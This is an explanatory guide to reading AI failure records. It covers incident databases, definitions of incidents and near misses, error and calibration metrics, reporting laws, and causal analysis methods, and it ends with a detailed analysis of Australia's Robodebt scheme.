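# Using Documented AI Failures to Design and Evaluate New Systems

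## Terms and measures needed to read a failure record

An AI failure record is an account of an AI system harming people or nearly harming them. It may be a court filing, an official investigation, a newspaper story or a scientific paper whose authors re-tested a model after its release. Hospitals, employers, courts, police forces and welfare offices have all used systems that later proved wrong, biased or useless, and many of those cases are public.

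Someone about to build, buy or approve a system in one of these fields will often find that a similar one has already failed. For example, a hospital may be considering software that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight, after a comparable product missed most such patients at another hospital. That might be a good reason to refuse the purchase. But if the failure came from the way the other hospital recorded its data, the buyer would learn more from a trial on local patients than from the bad press. Choosing between refusal and a trial requires some vocabulary for describing events and some arithmetic for describing errors.

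### The aviation model

The people who first collected AI failures took the idea from aviation. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators blamed a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly, along with confusion over air traffic terminology. They also learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same crash on the same approach. The United pilots had reported the ambiguous chart to their company, which had a new anonymous reporting scheme. Their colleagues and the federal regulator heard about the problem, but there was no accepted channel for warning other airlines. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) traces the national scheme for confidential, non-punitive reports to the discovery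 of this earlier incident. By its twentieth anniversary, the scheme had processed more than 338,000 reports.

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the field had no shared record of past failures, and introduced the AI Incident Database, a public archive, to provide one. McGregor partly credits aviation's shared records for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Their contribution is hard to determine because safety equipment and training improved over the same decades.

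McGregor wanted to copy the searchable archive and also a practice from computer security, which assigns every publicly known software vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. One imagined user is a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches for "translate" and finds a case in which software translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them" and the user was arrested. The officer cannot prevent every such error, but can insist that the site clearly label machine translations.

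McGregor acknowledged that the analogy is limited because aircraft accidents share a well-defined setting, while AI can be used anywhere. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) identified a second gap. It found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, which mature high-risk industries track routinely. Few reports like the United crew's exist for AI.

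### Incident, near miss and hazard

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" with an AI system implicated. Its editors record public allegations without ruling on them. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, use a but-for test to decide whether a system is implicated. They exclude a case if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only or main cause.

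An event counts as near harm if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, and something outside the system broke the chain. An example is a robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't near harm, because the system's own safeguard worked.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) was written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators borrow. It reserves "incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident",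 which includes near misses.

So the same event can carry different labels. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) cite Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as a near-harm incident, but under the OECD wording it is a hazard if nobody was harmed. The difference also matters legally because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act ties its reporting duty to "serious incidents", a term that excludes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Anyone comparing totals from two collections should first check how each defines an incident.

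The terms "incident", "near miss" and "hazard" are clearest when kept distinct. An incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm to people, property or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not. A hazard is anything about a system or its use that could plausibly lead to harm, whether or not an event has yet exposed it. For example, a laboratory demonstration that attackers could fool a certain type of model reveals a hazard but is not a near miss.

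### Harm and mechanism

The harm is what happened to people. The failure mechanism is the chain of conditions that led the system to cause it. News coverage tends to lead with the harm, but a designer mostly needs to know the mechanism.

The same harm can have different causes. Patients at two hospitals might each miss an urgent treatment after software ranks patients by need. At the first hospital, the model ranked the patient too low because the developers trained it on flawed data. At the second, the model ranked the patient correctly, but a nurse misread the screen. Retraining the model would help only the first hospital. The same cause can also lead to different harms, since flawed data in a recruiting tool could make an applicant miss out on an interview.

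The better reporting schemes therefore record harm and mechanism separately. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, sets out a form with one compulsory field for the type of harm, such as physical, economic or reputational, and another for the system's link to the event. The system may have directly caused the event, contributed to it or failed to act when it should have, or people may have relied on it too heavily, misused it or made an error of their own. Entries in this second field are a reporter's first guess at the mechanism and are no substitute for an investigation. A mechanism that recurs across several documented cases is a failure pattern, which is much better evidence about the next system than a single bad outcome.

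The possible failure mechanisms depend on the kind of system. A risk score estimates the chance that a person has or will develop a condition, or will do something such as commit another offence. Image and face matching compares a scan or photograph with stored examples and returns a label or a list of likely candidates. Rule-based automation applies instructions people wrote in advance, such as reducing a benefit whenever two government records disagree. It may involve no machine learning, but Atherton and McGregor count rules, human operators and office workflows as possible parts of an AI system, and failures often start in those parts. Language models generate text, and an agent is typically a language model with permission to act, for example by sending messages or changing account details. The measures below suit systems that give a yes or no, or a score that someone converts to a yes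 or no. For a language model, evaluators must first decide what counts as an error.

### Counting right and wrong flags

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use this probability to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, but they need a threshold, the value at which the model's output counts as a flag. The table below, called a confusion matrix, shows the results for 894 women at the commonly recommended threshold of 10%.

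| | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Most of the error rates in a failure record come from these four cells:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags: 414 of 434, or 95%. The false negative rate is the remainder, 5%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system leaves alone: 296 of 460, or 64%. The false positive rate is the remainder, 36%.
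- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 414 of 578, or 72%.

All of these figures depend on both the model and the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so a vendor can improve either error rate by worsening the other, without changing the model. An error rate reported without its threshold is therefore of little use to the next buyer. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a patient with cancer. Clinicians whom the ADNEX researchers consulted in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

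### Why rare conditions produce mostly false alarms

Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, the share of people who have the condition. Suppose we apply a test with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity to 10,000 people in two places.

| | Half have the condition | 7% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 700 |
| Right flags | 3,500 | 490 |
| Missed cases | 1,500 | 210 |
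| Wrong flags | 1,500 | 2,790 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 15% |

Nothing about the test changed between the columns. In the second place there are simply 9,300 people without the condition, and 30% of them is a large number. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The false positive rate is 30% in both columns, but 85% of the flags in the second column are wrong. A reader who mistakes the rate for the share of flags that are wrong will underestimate that share by a factor of nearly three. Accuracy, the share of all people whom the system classifies correctly, is even more misleading. It is 70% in both columns, yet a program that never flagged anybody would score 93% in the second. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, describes the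 same problem in screening for rare diseases.

Base rates can also differ between groups of people within one place. When they do, an imperfect system generally cannot equalise all its error measures across the groups. This conflict is central to the debate over criminal risk scores.

### Ranking, calibration and distribution shift

Developers often advertise AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a single number that needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on the 894 women.

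That is a good result, but it concerns only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so the model would advise against advanced surgery for all of them. Some researchers call AUROC misleading for rare conditions. Van Calster and colleagues disagree because AUROC measures what it is meant to measure, but they also hold that no AUROC value makes a model "useful". Both points seem right, and buyers should keep the second in mind when discussing a model with a vendor.

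Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what actually happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition. ADNEX underestimated the number of cancers, predicting roughly 353 when the women had 434, or 23% more. This error matters because surgeons compare the predicted probabilities with a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a woman whose true risk is 12% may appear to fall below it.

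A poorly calibrated model can still be useful. Van Calster and colleagues recommend judging usefulness by net benefit, which is the share of people who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with false positives weighted by how much less harmful a false alarm is than a missed case. At the 10% threshold, that weight is one ninth. ADNEX scored 0.44, and the same counts give 0.43 for the crude policy of giving everyone advanced surgery. The model did better than that policy, but by much less than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.91.

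ADNEX's developers built it on data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012, while the 894 women in the later study joined between 2015 and 2019. External validation means testing a model on people, places or periods other than those used to build it. It is meant to detect distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. The mildest form is a change in the base rate alone. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC then stay the same, and the damage appears in the positive predictive value, as in the invented test.

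Real shifts usually change several things at once. A new hospital may have different scanners, referral habits and proportions of sick patients, and then any of the measures can change. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) describes models that rank patients well but, in a new setting, give unreliable probabilities or perform erratically at the chosen threshold. A buyer who has only an AUROC from the developer's site therefore also needs to know the threshold, the local base rate and how the model performed on patients at other sites.

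## Where failures are recorded and what the records leave out

No single archive covers all AI failures, so a buyer has to search several, and the results depend heavily on who collected the cases and why. A hospital that wants to buy an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note, could start with the public repositories, which are quick to search. Its staff could then move on to regulators, courts and researchers, whose evidence is often better but more scattered.

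### Searching the public repositories

The AI Incident Database is a good place to start because editors review every entry. Its incident numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026, but there may be fewer live entries because editors retire duplicates. In Incident 1695, which is directly relevant to the purchase, an AI scribe reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's record.

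Under the database's definition, an incident needs at least one source that supports a specific event, and ordinary inconvenience does not count as harm. An entry gives a date, a short description, the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system, the people harmed and the systems involved, with the original reports attached. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to search system names, alternate spellings, locations and distinctive phrases before deciding a case is missing. The hospital should do the same, searching for "scribe", "transcription", "clinical notes" and each vendor's name.

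These rules exclude some evidence a buyer would want. Errors that stay inside testing usually don't qualify. If a study reports a pattern without identifying individual events, editors file it as an "issue", separately from incidents. A paper showing that a model missed most deteriorating patients at a large hospital might not be listed as an incident, though it would be stronger evidence than many of the incidents listed. But the list does include deliberate misuse of systems that worked as designed. Two entries from September 2026 concern American police officers who used licence-plate readers to track partners.

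The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes public events that could cause harm but may not have done so. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) lists the repository's fields, which include the system's purpose, the ethical issues, the consequences and any response. The hospital might find disputes there that never led to a documented injury, such as complaints about recording patients without consent.

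The OECD's monitor finds its cases automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on events tagged with AI concepts. Language models then label each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and fill in details such as the country, industry, severity and affected groups. The OECD does not verify the underlying news reports. The monitor is useful for finding very recent events, but a searcher should read the linked articles before trusting a label.

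The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic, as MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains. The tracker adds no cases of its own, but its ratings help sort a long list by severity. The number of ratings is not a count of harms, because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind.

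The AIAAIC and OECD sizes below come from the dataset that Popchanovska and colleagues assembled, so the live totals will differ. Adding the rows would count some events several times, because the same event can appear in more than one repository.

| Repository | Size | How cases enter | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Numbers up to 1697 | Submissions that editors review | Finding named systems and original reports |
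| AIAAIC | 1,478 entries | Submissions that editors review | Controversies and potential harms |
| OECD monitor | 7,027 entries | Automatic news scan | Recent events and hazards |
| MIT tracker | Same cases as the AI Incident Database | Language model rates existing reports | Sorting by severity |

### Regulators, courts, inquiries and researchers

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or an official investigation, and to supplement it with independent reporting. Buyers should do the same, because an institution's own document is authoritative about what the institution did but may be written to protect it from blame.

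Medical device manufacturers must report malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of the reports in the agency's central database. These reports and the agency's recall notices are useful for finding faults in a named product, but probably less useful for finding problems that arise from how a hospital uses it. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not legally be a medical device, in which case a lack of reports about it is little evidence that it hasn't failed.

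Lawsuits can reveal contracts and internal messages that reporters never see. Paeth and colleagues mention a Database of AI Litigation that collects such cases. But a complaint gives one side's account, a settlement without an admission leaves the allegations unproven, and companies sometimes use protective orders to keep evidence of defects from the public.

Public inquiries are usually the best source on causes, but most AI failures don't get one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes an analysis of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. The analyst was able to identify 24 sources of risk, from technology to organisational culture, because transport investigators had published so much detail.

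Audits and external validation studies can report error rates because they test a known number of cases. The hospital should search the medical literature for the product's name and check which version the researchers used, since a product can change substantially while keeping its name. Journalism is often the earliest record and may be the only one to include the patient's account, but it seldom explains the software.

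Healthcare also has its own reporting network. ECRI (2026), an American patient safety nonprofit, announced on 25 August that its network would take reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network has accepted reports about medical devices since 1972. Clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations. The hospital would need to look for these hazard reports because the original submissions are confidential.

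By November ECRI had begun receiving reports about AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). It also had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use, though its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable. Schabacker advised buyers to ask who else uses a device and whether those settings are comparable to their own. Calling those users could easily reveal more than any database, since other hospitals know about errors that nobody published.

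### Why incident counts cannot rank two systems

None of the four repositories counts how often people use a system without trouble. This makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate from their entries alone. Consider two invented scribes:

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 12 | 3 |
| Appointments | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Recorded incidents per million appointments | 6 | 30 |

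Scribe A has four times as many incidents, but scribe B has five times as many per appointment. Even this comparison assumes that people record the same share of each product's failures. In general:

recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures recorded

Suppose hospitals using scribe B check every note and publish one incident in five, while those using scribe A rarely check and publish one in fifty. Then scribe A caused 600 incidents, or 300 per million appointments, and scribe B caused 15, or 150 per million. Scribe A is now the worse product. The buyer needs these failure rates, but the repository gives only the number of published incidents.

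The AI Incident Database cites a fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile, a rate that depends on knowing how many miles passengers travelled. Atherton and McGregor accordingly warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of how much the systems are used and an account of coverage bias. Trends over time can also mislead, because the number of cases added in a month may not reflect how many failures occurred that month. In September 2026, for example, the database added a case that a Kansas television station had reported in October 2022.

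### Other gaps in the record

Most cases in the repositories come from news reports. Atherton and McGregor expect them to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language media, and to under-represent failures inside private organisations or routine administration. For example, a welfare office wrongly cutting payments by form letter is less likely to be recorded than a car crash. Repairs are also hard to find because, as Popchanovska and colleagues note, companies rarely publish engineering fixes, retraining or changes to monitoring.

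Near misses are mostly absent, even from collections whose rules allow them, because journalists seldom hear about errors that were caught, such as a false sentence that a doctor deleted. ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, but only 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Another 35% were unsure whether they had encountered a wrong output, and staff cannot report errors they don't recognise. The survey is small and cannot give a national rate. Poor recognition and reporting of harm is also a problem beyond AI, and it ranks fifth on ECRI's 2026 list of patient safety concerns.

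Some entries are also disputed, as shown by words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" in their titles. If later reporting shows that AI was not involved, the editors may reclassify or remove the entry, so a buyer should save a copy and note the date.

Repeated events are also hard to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or one for each family, and they could not clearly establish when it began or ended. The AI Incident Database can link separate events as "variants" if the system, causes and harms are similar. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, after which new coverage is likely to become a separate event. A long scandal could therefore count once in the AI Incident Database and several times in the OECD's monitor.

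### Who takes responsibility

Missing technical detail is perhaps the most serious problem for a designer. Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024 a scheme for classifying technical causes covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents. Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database falls short of its original aim, because news reports rarely explain enough for a developer to avoid the same mistake. They argue that the database is more useful for learning who is held accountable for a failure, and how.

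Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, sorting them by developer, deployer and type of victim. They then studied the 48 incidents that had drawn a formal response and compared similar cases with and without one. Identifying the responsible company did not bring better accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, produced the greatest demand for legislation. Harmed organisations tended to receive more substantial responses than individual users did. For example, an organisation might get a formal investigation and a user a blog post. Richards and colleagues call this last finding tentative, and the others also need some caution because they rest on 48 cases from a skewed sample.

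Richards and colleagues found formal responses to only 5% of their incidents, but Popchanovska and colleagues found some reported response in 71% of the entries they studied. Much of the gap probably comes from how they defined a response. Richards and colleagues relied on a tag for official acknowledgements by the alleged developer or deployer, while Popchanovska and colleagues also included lawsuits, regulators' orders and denials. A hospital that reads "the vendor responded" should therefore find out what the vendor did.

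### Who must report, and from when

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. Breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify.

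The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Buyers are unlikely to see many reports under the Act's serious-incident rule before those dates.

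American state laws on AI incidents mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives their developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027.

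A "critical safety incident" means something like an injury after a model is stolen, a catastrophic harm, or a model escaping its developer's control and hurting someone. A scribe that invents drug use would not normally qualify, nor would a recruiting tool that rejects older applicants or a flawed risk score in a courtroom. The duty to report device malfunctions covers some medical AI, but these state laws create no comparable duty for employers, courts or police forces. But Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and deployers to report algorithmic discrimination, as Paeth and colleagues noted. Legislators have since changed its timetable, so buyers there should check the current text.

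### Lessons from nine other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm and can lead to penalties. Voluntary reporting can capture near misses and minor faults, which are far more common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Few systems handle both kinds of reporting well, since people who fear a penalty are reluctant to report their own mistakes.

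Mandatory reporting can reduce harm, but loopholes weaken it. After American states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

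Voluntary reporting depends on trust. Aviation's confidential scheme has received more than two million reports, partly because NASA runs it and cannot punish airlines. The railways set up a similar scheme, also under NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies took part. Confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough. Aviation's regulator had also involved the industry in designing its scheme from early on.

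AI developers may be more like the railways, because they compete hard and are reluctant to share technical information. ECRI's network may do better, since it relies on hospitals and clinicians who have used it for decades. A hospital can also copy the division internally by requiring staff to report harm from the scribe and accepting reports of near misses without blame.

### Writing up a case

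The hospital should write a short record of each case it finds, beginning with the name of the original source document. The record should list the date of the event separately from the date of publication, and include the product's version if anyone has disclosed it. Articles that repeat the same press release should be counted as one source.

The labels "alleged", "admitted", "found by a court or regulator" and "measured in an independent test" are usually enough to describe the strength of the evidence, provided that each one applies to a particular claim. For example, a company may admit that its AI scribe wrote a false sentence but deny that the sentence delayed anyone's treatment.

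The hospital should record the operator's reply in its own entry and keep the vendor's answer separate from that of the clinic or office using the product. The entry should show whether each of them accepted the account, disputed it, promised a change or said nothing, and when staff last checked. An announced fix should be recorded as a promise until someone confirms it.

Finally, the record should list what is unknown. This nearly always includes how many times the system was used, and often whether a person reviewed the output before it caused harm. The cause may also be unknown. A false sentence in a clinical note could come from misheard speech, text the model invented, or another patient's file, and the hospital would need a different test for each.

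## Working out why a system failed

A case record often lists the cause as unknown, but an analyst can usually get further, even from outside the organisation. The work has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the timeline, starting with the decision to build or buy the system. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, argue that AI cases need longer and more detailed timelines than aviation or cybersecurity cases, because developers change datasets and retrain models after launch.
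2. List what people claimed about the system, and beside each claim write down what anyone had tested. A vendor may say that a model works in any hospital after trying it in one.
3. Find the decisions that let the fault reach people. Somebody launched the system, removed a check or carried on after a warning. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the useful records here include design changes after launch, documented safeguards, and the routes for approving decisions and escalating concerns.
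4. Ask which test or safeguard would have caught the fault, and when. If the explanation doesn't suggest one, it is probably still too vague. "The algorithm was biased" gives the next designer nothing to test.

### Classifying causes

Outsiders usually have to infer what press reports leave out. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) offers a way to make these inferences openly. Its Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has labels for what a system was for, how its developers built it, and the technical causes of its failure.

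One example is the mistranslated "good morning" that led to an arrest. The system's goal, translation, is obvious from the news reports. The annotator then looks up other translation failures in the AI Incident Database, works out which methods such systems probably use, and uses expert knowledge to propose causes. Annotators tie each label to a passage in the reports and mark the label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if the evidence is weaker.

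In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential". The share was probably higher for causes alone, because the total includes goals, which are nearly always known. A chart of the most common causes would therefore be largely expert guesses, some influenced by guesses about earlier cases. The labels are more useful for deciding what to investigate next.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, start from a blunter observation, which is that many deployed systems simply don't work. They examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, mostly from the AIAAIC repository, and sorted the failures into four groups:

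- Impossible tasks are jobs that no model could do, either because the idea is unsound or because the necessary data doesn't exist. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face.
- Engineering failures include bad designs, careless implementation and missing safety features. Idaho's developers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of errors before they could produce a formula for limiting disability assistance.
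- Post-deployment failures appear when a system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its designers did not plan for. A Google search on what to do during a seizure returned a list of things *not* to do.
- Communication failures are false or misleading claims about what a product can do. The start-up ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that dozens of human accountants mostly did by hand.

The groups call for different responses. Better data might have rescued Idaho's formula, but no amount of data would make faces reveal criminality.

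Some cases don't fit the taxonomy well. Britain's Home Office began cancelling students' visas after a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating and classed 58% of 58,459 English tests as invalid. Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure because the process put far more effort into finding cheats than into protecting the innocent. But the Home Office also lacked the expertise to validate the results and acted on them before getting an expert opinion. That decision seems at least as important, but the taxonomy has no category for it because Raji and colleagues chose to focus on the product and leave out failures in its surroundings.

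### Looking for missing controls

Systems accident analysis concentrates on the surroundings in which a system failed. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed a leading method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). CAST treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Many investigations instead look for the part that broke or the person who made a mistake.

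The analysts first define the loss and the hazard that led to it. They then draw the control structure, showing who instructs whom and what feedback each receives. For each person, office or piece of software, they ask what it was supposed to control, what it did and what information it had. With people, they also ask why the action seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or pressure to cut costs. A full analysis needs interviews and internal documents, but a buyer can use even a rough drawing to work out what to ask the vendor.

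Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, also prefer studying a system's properties to looking for a root cause. They describe the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens when the holes line up. The model is helpful, but it makes safeguards look more independent than they often are. If one reviewer relies on another's word, a single false assurance can get past both, as happened repeatedly in Robodebt.

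### Robodebt: the faulty calculation

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme was rule-based automation. Its record is unusually complete because a Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Most of what follows comes from the Commission's overview, as reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

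The software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while on benefit. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period, which was often a whole year. The department then demanded repayment of any benefit that this average appeared to rule out. But the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

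Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and goes on benefit, truthfully declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The debt depends on the benefit rules, so this example uses an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100.

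| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |

The person appears to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, plus the scheme's 10% penalty of A$585, but actually owes nothing. The annual income figure was correct, so checking the accuracy of the tax data would not have revealed the problem.

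Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had a year much like this. She worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, discusses her case. Its author, Peter Whiteford, analysed the government's data for the Royal Commission. Among benefit recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to at most 10% for parenting payments. Whiteford's data began in 2010–11, so officials could have run much the same check before launch and found that averaging was wrong for nearly all recipients with earnings.

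### Robodebt: how the fault reached people

As early as late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March they had prepared a version of the plan for Cabinet that didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that a senior official at Human Services deliberately misled colleagues at Social Services by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. In 2018 outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the government did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

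The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing the most likely and largest overpayments. They had contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer before raising a debt. Under the scheme, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. To push people online, staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, and some letters went to old addresses.

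In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Officials could reasonably have concluded that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. Complaints soon followed. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. By January the press was running many stories about wrong debts, including an account of a young man's suicide. Tribunal members also set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department did what the tribunal directed in each case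 but otherwise ignored its reasoning, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish these decisions.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, reported on the scheme in April 2017. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) summarised the report as finding that testing was inadequate and staff training was worse, but that the system could assess debts correctly. An analyst who trusted the report would have blamed a botched rollout and missed the faulty rule. The Ombudsman had accepted an explanation from Social Services that the Royal Commission later found to be untrue. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

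The government stopped the averaging in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. They can be read as a list of missing controls, much as a CAST analysis would produce:

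| What went wrong | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|
| Cabinet did not see the legal doubts | Attach any advice on the need for new legislation to the proposal |
| Officials overestimated the number and size of debts | Document the assumptions and data behind savings estimates |
| Staff struggled with the system | Consult frontline staff and respond to their feedback |
| Tribunal rulings changed only individual cases | Publish significant rulings and bring them to senior officials |
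| The Ombudsman accepted a false explanation | Give departments a legal duty to assist investigations |
| Recipients could not understand the calculation | Explain automated decisions plainly and publish the rules for expert scrutiny |

### Hindsight bias

Robodebt's flaw looks obvious to anyone who has seen the arithmetic, which makes it hard to judge the people who missed it. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who didn't know did. They did so even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

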